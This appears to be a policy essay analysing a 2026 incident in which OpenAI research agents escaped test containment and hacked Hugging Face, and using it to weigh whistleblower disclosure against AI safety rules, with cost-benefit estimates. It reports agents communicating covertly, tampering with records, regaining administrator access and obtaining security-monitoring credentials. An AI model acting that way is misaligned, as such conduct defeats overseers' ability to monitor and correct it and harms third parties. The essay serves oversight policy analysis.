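OpenAI staff saw the agents misbehave in late May, but what they saw did not reach everyone who needed it. On-call staff traced the June 27 alert to agents communicating with one another and misjudged this information. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

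### Running the test on the real dates

An employee who started the 95-day process on May 26 would have finished it on August 29, seven weeks after the breach began and three days after OpenAI published its own report. An insider who gave the company 30 days from the same date and then gave two authorities another 21 would have been free to go public on July 16, the day Hugging Face announced the attack.

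The 10-day channel would have done much better. A warning sent on May 26 would have led to a pause on June 5, 36 days before the breach. A warning sent on June 27, the day of the alert, would have led to one on July 7, four days before the breach. If the employee had waited until the July 5 incident, the pause would have come four days after the breach, even through this channel.

Pausing in early June might have not only delayed the tests but also kept the research model from learning some of the behaviour it later used against Hugging Face. OpenAI trained the model during the weeks when agents were using the internal software to swap messages, and its investigators found that unauthorised communication became more common over one of the training runs. The effect of a pause on what the model learned is an inference, since nobody has retrained the same model without the message board.

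The attack itself was too fast for any of these processes. Sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) said it took the models hours, whereas a human hacker would have needed weeks. A warning could have helped only during the weeks of build-up before it.

OpenAI was also slow to discover its own part in the attack. Its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) said it had found the suspicious activity internally. That is true of the alert on July 19, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face had told the public about the attack. By the time the two companies spoke, Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. The statement also did not mention the signs OpenAI's staff had seen in May and June.

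### Whether OpenAI had to tell a government

California's SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the breach. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The breach had not killed or injured anyone, so most of the law's incident categories did not apply.

It is less clear whether the incident fits the category for a model that deceives its developer. SB 53 excludes deception only when it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking. OpenAI's investigators also found that some models had tried to erase or tamper with records of their work. The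 state would still have had to show that this deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which is probably why it did not pursue the point.

Under the vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. If the unauthorised internet access in late May had counted as one, the state could have known about it six weeks before the breach. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law, but by September he was saying that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

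The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models without undue delay. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, so the duty may not have applied to the main model in the intrusion, which OpenAI had never put on the market. It might have applied to a second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI had already released that model in the EU.

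There is no public sign that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg only that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI did file an EU report about another case, in which its agents took over an abandoned German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to one another. The European Commission confirmed receiving the report but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers had found the wiki before any official did. OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before they told the public.

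As the wiki illustrates, a reporting deadline starts only when the company knows there is something to report. A law can require a report within five or fifteen days, but if nobody notices the agents for two months, the authority hears nothing during that time.

### How quickly people responded

OpenAI acted within days once it had linked its models to the attack. It blocked the hacking test on July 20, shut down work with that family of research models by July 23, and stopped training and using the main model on July 25. It also delayed other large training runs and accepted controls that slowed its research. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in late August some model work was still on hold and OpenAI was delaying its next major model, Astra. Axios reported Astra's release in early September, so the pause was partial and fairly short.

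People outside OpenAI wanted more information almost immediately. By July 24, AI executives were publicly asking the company to explain how the attack had happened (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published its full account about a month later. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour, which readers could compare with OpenAI's account.

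In the last week of July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to deliberately slow AI research if that ever became necessary. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, does not call for a slowdown now. It also does not mention the Hugging Face breach, which the organisers may not have known about when they started work on the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, so signing took much less courage than contradicting an employer. Jason Wolfe, a signatory at OpenAI, wanted more openness about how companies train models and use them internally, but warned that "transparency alone won't solve an international race."

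Governments moved more slowly:

- Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of August 24, about five weeks after the company's first statement.
- A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.
- The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported. It had begun the investigation that summer.
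- California had sued OpenAI by November 16, almost four months after the first statement. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported the state's claim that a lack of safeguards had led to the breach.
- Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by early December, according to Transformer, but none was law.

In August, before most of this had happened, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Publicity sped up the political debate, but a legislature that starts work after a breach can only prevent later breaches.

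### Would a public warning have stopped it?

Supporters of public disclosure can point out that the internal warnings failed. Two employees correctly identified the problem and told the right people, but the executives put the release schedule first. After the breach became public, the company shut down a model, tightened its security and delayed other work within days. If it could do this in late July, it could have done it in early June. OpenAI had also responded quickly to public embarrassment over its exit contracts.

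The comparison overstates the effect of publicity, though, because by late July OpenAI faced more than bad press. Its models had attacked another company, the FBI was involved, and OpenAI could expect lawsuits. A newspaper story in June about poorly monitored tests would have created none of those pressures.

Sceptics can reply that nobody outside OpenAI would have acted before July 11. The signs looked minor at the time, even to staff who understood the systems. Few readers would have seen an agent leaving notes for other agents as the start of a break-in, even if they found it odd. In 2024, Saunders told the Senate about weak security at OpenAI, but Congress still had not passed the protections or testing requirements he asked for. Even after the breach, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China would not. It seems unlikely that the administration would have stopped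 OpenAI's tests because of a few strange messages in May.

The sceptics are probably right about governments. I think a public warning would have been more likely to sway OpenAI itself, but only if it had been early and specific. If an employee had announced in early June that models were reaching the internet during tests, with documents to prove it, that might well have embarrassed the company into monitoring them properly. A general complaint about inadequate monitoring probably would not have worked, because the company could have replied that it took monitoring very seriously.

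A private warning to Hugging Face might have worked better than either, because the company did not need a law or press coverage to protect its own servers. In May it could have searched for leaked credentials and watched for unusual activity. Yet neither SB 53 nor the federal whistleblower bill protects an employee who warns the likely victim. Adding potential victims to the list of people an employee can safely warn would be a small change, at least where the employee can describe the threat without revealing how to carry it out.

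Nobody tried a public warning, so the case cannot settle which side is right. It also cannot show how often internal warnings succeed, because a company that heeds a warning and fixes the problem has no breach to explain. Most of the detailed record comes from OpenAI, which prepared it with lawyers during state investigations. The dates are probably reliable, since Hugging Face and outside investigators could check many of them, but the explanation of why staff let the tests continue deserves more caution.

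### Which dangers leave enough time

Disclosure is best suited to dangers that are slow and repairable. Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects insurance claims, costing patients $1 million a day. Losses would reach $95 million under a 95-day process and $10 million under a 10-day one. Because the insurer can repay people in either case, even a late warning is well worth having.

Most of the damage at Hugging Face was **fast and repairable**. Agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, much of it within 13 hours (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). No employee could have found a lawyer in that time. But the companies could replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers, and disclosure afterwards helped other people. OpenAI could compare Hugging Face's announcement with its own records, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed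 that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

Some of the damage was harder to repair. An agent copied private test data into a public dataset, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy of data that has been online. Parts of a single incident can therefore belong in different categories.

Irreversible dangers need a stricter timing test. The warning must arrive while someone can still prevent the harm, and that chance may end long before anyone gets hurt. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights on day 20, and a terrorist uses them to make a biological weapon on day 300. A warning that arrives on day 95 comes 205 days before the attack, but it is 75 days too late because nobody can recall the weights.

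Authorities should be willing to order a short pause on weaker evidence when the next step is irreversible, because that step may already have been taken by the time they are certain.

### Models that never leave the company

A model's release date gives evaluators a deadline, and an employee who sees a problem knows roughly how much time is left. A model that a company uses only internally has no release date, and outsiders may not know it exists. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was used only internally.

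Under SB 53, large developers must normally send the state a summary of internal risk every three months. The breach came 60 days after the first message among OpenAI's agents, so the whole episode could have fallen between two summaries. A summary would also have left out the episode if OpenAI's assessors had misjudged the signs the way the on-call staff did.

Internal models may also become dangerous faster as they take over more of a company's research. The employees' open letter reported that leading AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". Problems can also spread from one model to another. On July 19, a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. An employee who reported just the first model would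 have described only part of the danger.

Sending certain alerts to an outside authority automatically could save time. If OpenAI's monitoring tool had done this on June 27, a second group of experts could have questioned the decision to continue, without any employee having to risk their career to alert them. The authority would receive many false alarms, so the law would have to limit the reporting requirement to a few serious events, such as a model reaching the internet without permission. Automatic alerts would also help only when the tool worked, and agents eventually obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring.

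### Rules take time as well

Supporters of disclosure can fairly reply that rules are slower than any of these processes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began only on August 2, 2026, three weeks after the breach. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people. In California, SB 53 took effect 15 months after the veto of SB 1047, and it did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

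Whistleblower laws also take time to pass. Congress still had not passed Grassley's bill 19 months after he introduced it. Until it does, a warning system that depends on the bill is no faster than a rule that also needs new legislation.

Legislators face the delay of making a rule only once, and the rule is then in force before each new danger appears, whereas every new warning faces its own delays. If California had already required companies to stop a test when a model reached the internet without permission, that duty would have applied on May 26 without anyone having to find a lawyer or persuade an executive. OpenAI would still have had to comply, but an employee who saw the company ignore the rule would have had a violation to report.

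Rules lose this advantage when the danger is new, because nobody has written the right one yet. OpenAI's investigators found that the automatic review system OpenAI uses with its public products would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. A rule requiring such monitoring during internal tests could have stopped the breach within hours. Few legislators would have thought of that rule before July 2026, but two OpenAI employees had been complaining for months about the lack of monitoring.

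## Deciding which rules disclosure can replace

The case for replacing a rule with disclosure depends on whether a warning could do what the rule does. A rule requiring companies to monitor their internal tests might have stopped the Hugging Face breach, while one requiring another quarterly form would probably have changed nothing.

### The jobs of a risk rule

A risk rule can do up to four things: make someone look for dangers, force a company to take precautions before anyone gets hurt, produce evidence that outsiders can check, and give someone the power to stop the activity.

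Warnings from employees can replace a rule that lists the exact tests a company must run, but not a general duty to test. A list of tests would soon go out of date, and compulsory tests find only what their designers thought to look for, while insiders are good at finding dangers that nobody expected. But employees can't report a bad result unless somebody ran the test, so if a company cuts its testing to save time, its staff have less to report.

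Warnings are much worse at getting precautions in place. Good security protects a model's weights even if nobody knows a theft is planned, but nobody can give a warning until they have noticed a problem. Fear of exposure may persuade a company to improve its security in advance. That may be enough when the company can repair the damage and compensate the victims, but it cannot recall stolen weights.

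A warning can prove that a company skipped a test, but a company can also skip a test without any insider reporting it. In the earlier example of 1,000 suspected problems, insiders report 58 and stay silent about the other 942, of which 30 are real. Their silence lowers the chance that a given problem is real only from 5 percent to about 3 percent. Anyone who needs assurance that a model is safe, such as a hospital or a regulator, has to get it from tests and inspections.

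The power to stop a model has to come from the law, but a law allowing short emergency pauses does not need many detailed rules. The legislature might also have to ensure that a pause is technically possible. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

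Without a statute, governments improvise, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic's model Fable. LawAI took no position on whether the decision was wise, but objected that the government had relied on powers never designed for AI and had given the company no due process.

### What current and proposed rules require

The EU has the most demanding rules now in force. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

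Signatories must examine at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. They decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and may not go ahead with a model that exceeds that level. They must normally bring in independent evaluators, and must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release. They must also make a first report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act's rules on these models.

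The code does all four jobs to some extent, because the Commission can also withdraw a model from the market. But each company sets its own level of acceptable risk, so the code requires only the precautions needed to meet that level.

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's SB 53, and KPMG reports that both states' laws take effect on January 1, 2027. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas SB 53 normally gives them 15 days. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* identifies as the law's main addition to the other two. The auditor checks whether a company has complied with its duties, so a company with a weak safety framework could pass.

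The Trump administration has also asked for audits, without a law requiring them. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, September 30, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to a four-point plan built around outside audits and internal controls. The plan had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now promised that by December 31 they will hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board-level review by then.

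These promises are voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and keep its promise even if the auditor had seen nothing. An employee could tell the public that the audit was a sham, but would have no violation of the accord to report, because the accord is not law.

Three federal proposals would go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

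- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would have independent organisations evaluate models but set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would also use independent organisations, and a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people.

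All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act could also limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require humans to keep overseeing AI research.

| Measure | Who checks the company | Who can stop a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | AI Office, usually with outside evaluators | European Commission | In force; the code is voluntary |
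| SB 53 | State officials, mostly from the company's own documents | Nobody | In force |
| New York law | State officials, mostly from the company's own documents | Nobody | Starts January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Yearly outside auditor | Nobody | Starts January 2027 |
| White House accord | Auditor the company hires | Nobody | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Federal government | Proposal |
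| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Federal government, by refusing approval | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |

State rules therefore mostly produce evidence, which is what disclosure already does best, so opponents of prescriptive rules have fairly little to object to in them. The federal proposals add the power to stop a developer from proceeding, which warnings cannot provide.

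They also depend on people who may not be available. OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules would have the government's AI testing centre assess models before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that this requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It added that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private testers.

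Their independence is not guaranteed either. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an AP story, reported that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Private auditors may be lenient because they hope the company will hire them again. Employees can expose a biased official or a lenient auditor, but only if the law lets them report to someone other than that official or auditor.

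### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53's defenders see it largely as a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in bad policies but waiting too long may leave people unprotected. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own precautions and requiring them to disclose the evidence behind them, while officials check the companies' claims.

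The report calls the law a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also has to settle basic questions, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be.

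The report's contributors know SB 53 well but are not neutral. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, helped write the expert report on which the law is based, and another contributor now works for the state office that receives the law's incident reports. Their support for the law makes their list of unfinished work more convincing.

SB 53's biggest failure so far is that it did not bring in evidence from the Hugging Face breach, probably the most informative AI incident of the year. A better definition of an incident would help. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, did not require an incident to have caused actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. But the draft left out models that deceive their developers to get around controls, which SB 53 covers. A good law would cover both this kind of deception and incidents that caused no actual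 harm.

There is little public evidence about enforcement, and no fine under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI may show how far the state's powers reach. The state's first yearly summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, so outsiders can't tell whether companies have had few incidents, reported few of them, or reported many confidentially. The lack of public fines and incident data is therefore not evidence that the law is working.

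### Do disclosure laws delay stronger rules?

Some evidence supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider's worry that disclosure displaces stronger rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills shifted from liability towards transparency after SB 1047, partly because of the controversy over it.

New York is a clearer example. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. California then enacted SB 53, which contains no such ban. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes, the governor's amendments brought New York's law much closer to California's. They also removed the ban. The governor might have weakened the bill anyway, but SB 53 gave New York a milder law to copy.

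Supporters of disclosure claim the opposite, that it gives legislators the evidence they need to write stronger rules. Events in 2026 support them too. Illinois started from the same model and added audits. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August, a month after the Hugging Face breach, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill. The breach is also part of the case for the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models escape from tests and hack other companies.

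Warnings also seem to have mattered. In September, Schiff cited that week's warnings from experts and AI executives as a reason to legally require independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). He introduced the MONITOR Act less than three months later.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers to prevent catastrophic risks, according to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The revised version would not override stronger state laws. It also lost its Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, at least for now, so it may be harder to pass.

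Disclosure has probably increased the pressure for rules, but the evidence that moved Congress came from a public disaster, not from documents that companies filed under SB 53. Those rules are also still only proposals. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

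A legislature that wants disclosure to lead to rules could write a requirement into the law, such as a vote on containment rules within 90 days of any incident in which a model breaks into another company's systems. A later legislature could still reject the rules, but it would have to do so in a public vote.

### How rules and warnings help each other

Employees can usually report a danger more safely when it violates a rule. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would protect employees in the state who reported violations of a new federal AI rule, even if Congress did not mention whistleblowers. If the kill-switch bill became law, an engineer who knew that a company's shutdown system did not work could safely report it to the authorities. Today the same engineer might have to argue that the fault created a catastrophic risk.

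Employees can reveal that a company is evading a rule. Volkswagen evaded strict limits on diesel emissions with software that recognised when a car was undergoing the compulsory official test and reduced pollution only then. In 2014 outside researchers measured much higher emissions on the road, but Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's 2017 plea agreement, an employee disobeyed supervisors' instructions in August 2015 and told California officials that the cars behaved differently during tests.

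The employee's account mattered because the cars had exceeded a legal limit, and regulators were refusing to approve the next year's models until Volkswagen explained the results. But years of official tests had not exposed the cheating. AI regulators should expect similar trouble, since models can also recognise when they are being tested, sometimes without anyone having designed them to.

Audits would benefit from the same combination. An auditor may not know what is missing from the documents a company hands over, but an employee may know which test to ask for. SB 53 does not list auditors among the people employees can safely report a danger to. Any state that requires audits should let employees and contractors speak to the auditor in private and forbid the company to punish them for it. The companies could do this voluntarily for the auditors they have promised the White House.

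Rules can also discourage warnings. Staff may assume a model is safe because it has passed the official test, or that the auditor will deal with a problem they have noticed. Managers can say the same to an employee who complains. A rule should therefore make clear that passing a test does not excuse the company from acting on a danger it learns about later.

### What the rules cost

Opponents of AI rules often call them expensive, but there are few good cost figures for frontier AI. The fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) describes differing state laws as a costly way to regulate. Engine, a group that represents startups, argued in *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* that compulsory audits in one state bill would create "a costly barrier to entry", and that the industry had neither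 enough auditors nor settled standards for them to apply.

Engine's complaint about cost hardly applies to the Illinois law, because only large frontier developers have to hire an auditor. If an audit cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, even the smallest company covered would pay less than 1 percent of its revenue. The complaint about standards is more serious, because companies may pay for reports that prove very little if nobody agrees on what a good audit involves.

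When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk AI system, costing about €170,000, would need €6,000 to €7,000 of work to comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking. Together that is about 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. These figures are a poor guide to what OpenAI or Google would pay, because they predate the Act's final text and cover products such as hiring software, not frontier models, which cost far more to build. However, the cost of much of the work, such as writing a safety framework, doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of the model.

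Delays could easily hurt frontier developers more than paperwork would. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of new models before release. According to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, but the final order allowed 30 after Trump worried about the country's lead over China. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn that even 30 days could hold up businesses that depend on new models.

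If a new model would earn $6 billion a year, a 30-day delay postpones about $490 million of revenue and a 90-day delay about $1.5 billion. The company may earn most of that money later, but it may lose some to a competitor. Society loses when people have to wait for a useful model, but not when a sale moves from one company to another. Evaluators can shorten the delay by testing a model while the company is still developing it, as the SAFE AI Act would have them do.

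Some supporters of rules also worry about the cost of detailed ones. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, he said that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." He prefers competing private verifiers that are accountable for real-world results. This might keep costs down, but companies would be tempted to choose the most lenient verifier, so a public authority would have to check the verifiers.

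Having no rules also has drawbacks for companies, as Anthropic found when the government acted against Fable. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made the government justify an emergency order at a quick hearing, with a right of appeal to the courts. The bill also set heavy civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, but a company might still prefer it to an order with no hearing.

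### Comparing a rule with warnings alone

Suppose a regulator is deciding whether a rule is worth its cost, and a model has a 2 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected loss is $200 million a year.

With no rule, a warning prevents harm only if four steps succeed. An insider must notice the danger in time (80 percent likely), report it (40 percent) and be believed (70 percent), and then somebody must act before the harm occurs (50 percent). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. The chance that all four succeed is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 11.2 percent, so warnings prevent about $22 million of expected harm a year.

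A rule on its own would prevent 40 percent of the harm, or $80 million a year. If the rule and the warnings work independently, warnings also prevent 11.2 percent of the harm the rule misses, so together they prevent about 46.7 percent, or $93 million. Adding the rule to the warnings prevents about $71 million more each year, so the rule is worth having if its total yearly cost to everyone is less than that. Adding warnings to the rule prevents about $13 million more, which is probably still worth the cost because protecting whistleblowers is cheap.

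In general, the value of adding a rule is the yearly chance of harm × the size of the harm × the share the rule prevents × the share warnings miss. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last two rows, where the rule also affects the warnings.

| Change to the example | Extra harm the rule prevents per year |
|---|---|
| None | $71 million |
| The yearly chance of harm is 0.2 percent | $7 million |
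| The harm would cost $100 billion | $710 million |
| Each step of a warning succeeds 90 percent of the time | $28 million |
| The rule prevents only 10 percent of the harm | $18 million |
| The rule raises the chance of reporting to 60 percent and of action to 80 percent | $90 million |
| The rule makes staff complacent and halves the chance of reporting | $64 million |

The size and likelihood of the harm matter most, and experts disagree most about these two figures. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is ten times less likely will reject many rules that others consider essential, even if they agree about everything else. Better warnings reduce the rule's value but do not eliminate it. Even if every step has a 90 percent chance of working, the warnings fail for about a third of dangers.

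The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a rule and a warning may catch the same obvious dangers and miss the same subtle ones. If the rule would stop every danger that warnings would stop, the rule adds only $58 million and warnings add nothing to the rule. If they never catch the same danger, the rule adds the full $80 million and warnings add $22 million. The rule is worth having at a cost of $50 million in all of these cases, but the value of adding warnings depends heavily on the overlap. Employees should therefore look particularly for dangers that the official tests don't cover.

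Delay can make the rule cost more than it is worth. If the rule held up one model that earns $6 billion a year for 30 days each year, and the permanent loss to society equaled 15 percent of the postponed revenue, the delay would cost about $74 million, slightly more than the rule's benefit. If the same tests caused no delay, the rule's benefit would easily exceed its cost. Legislators should therefore worry more about the timing of a test than about the length of its written requirements.

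Deaths are harder to include in the formula. If each life is valued at $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies often use, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of that each year would be an expected annual loss of $1 billion, and the rule would prevent about $355 million more of that loss than warnings alone. Many people would also pay extra to avoid a disaster that society could not recover from, and the expected loss does not include that extra amount.

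This calculation is best done one rule at a time, because laws usually bundle good rules with weak ones. Suppose, keeping the original figures, that a containment rule costs $10 million a year and prevents 15 percent of the harm on its own. Added to warnings, it prevents about $27 million more in harm, so it is well worth having. A quarterly form that costs $5 million and prevents 1 percent adds less than $2 million, so the legislature should drop it and rely on warnings.

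The FRONTIER Act's July text (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) instead defined acceptable precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion of benefits and $200 million of expected harm would pass, even if its developer had skipped $5 million of further precautions that would have halved the harm. The law's test should be whether each further precaution would prevent more harm than it costs.
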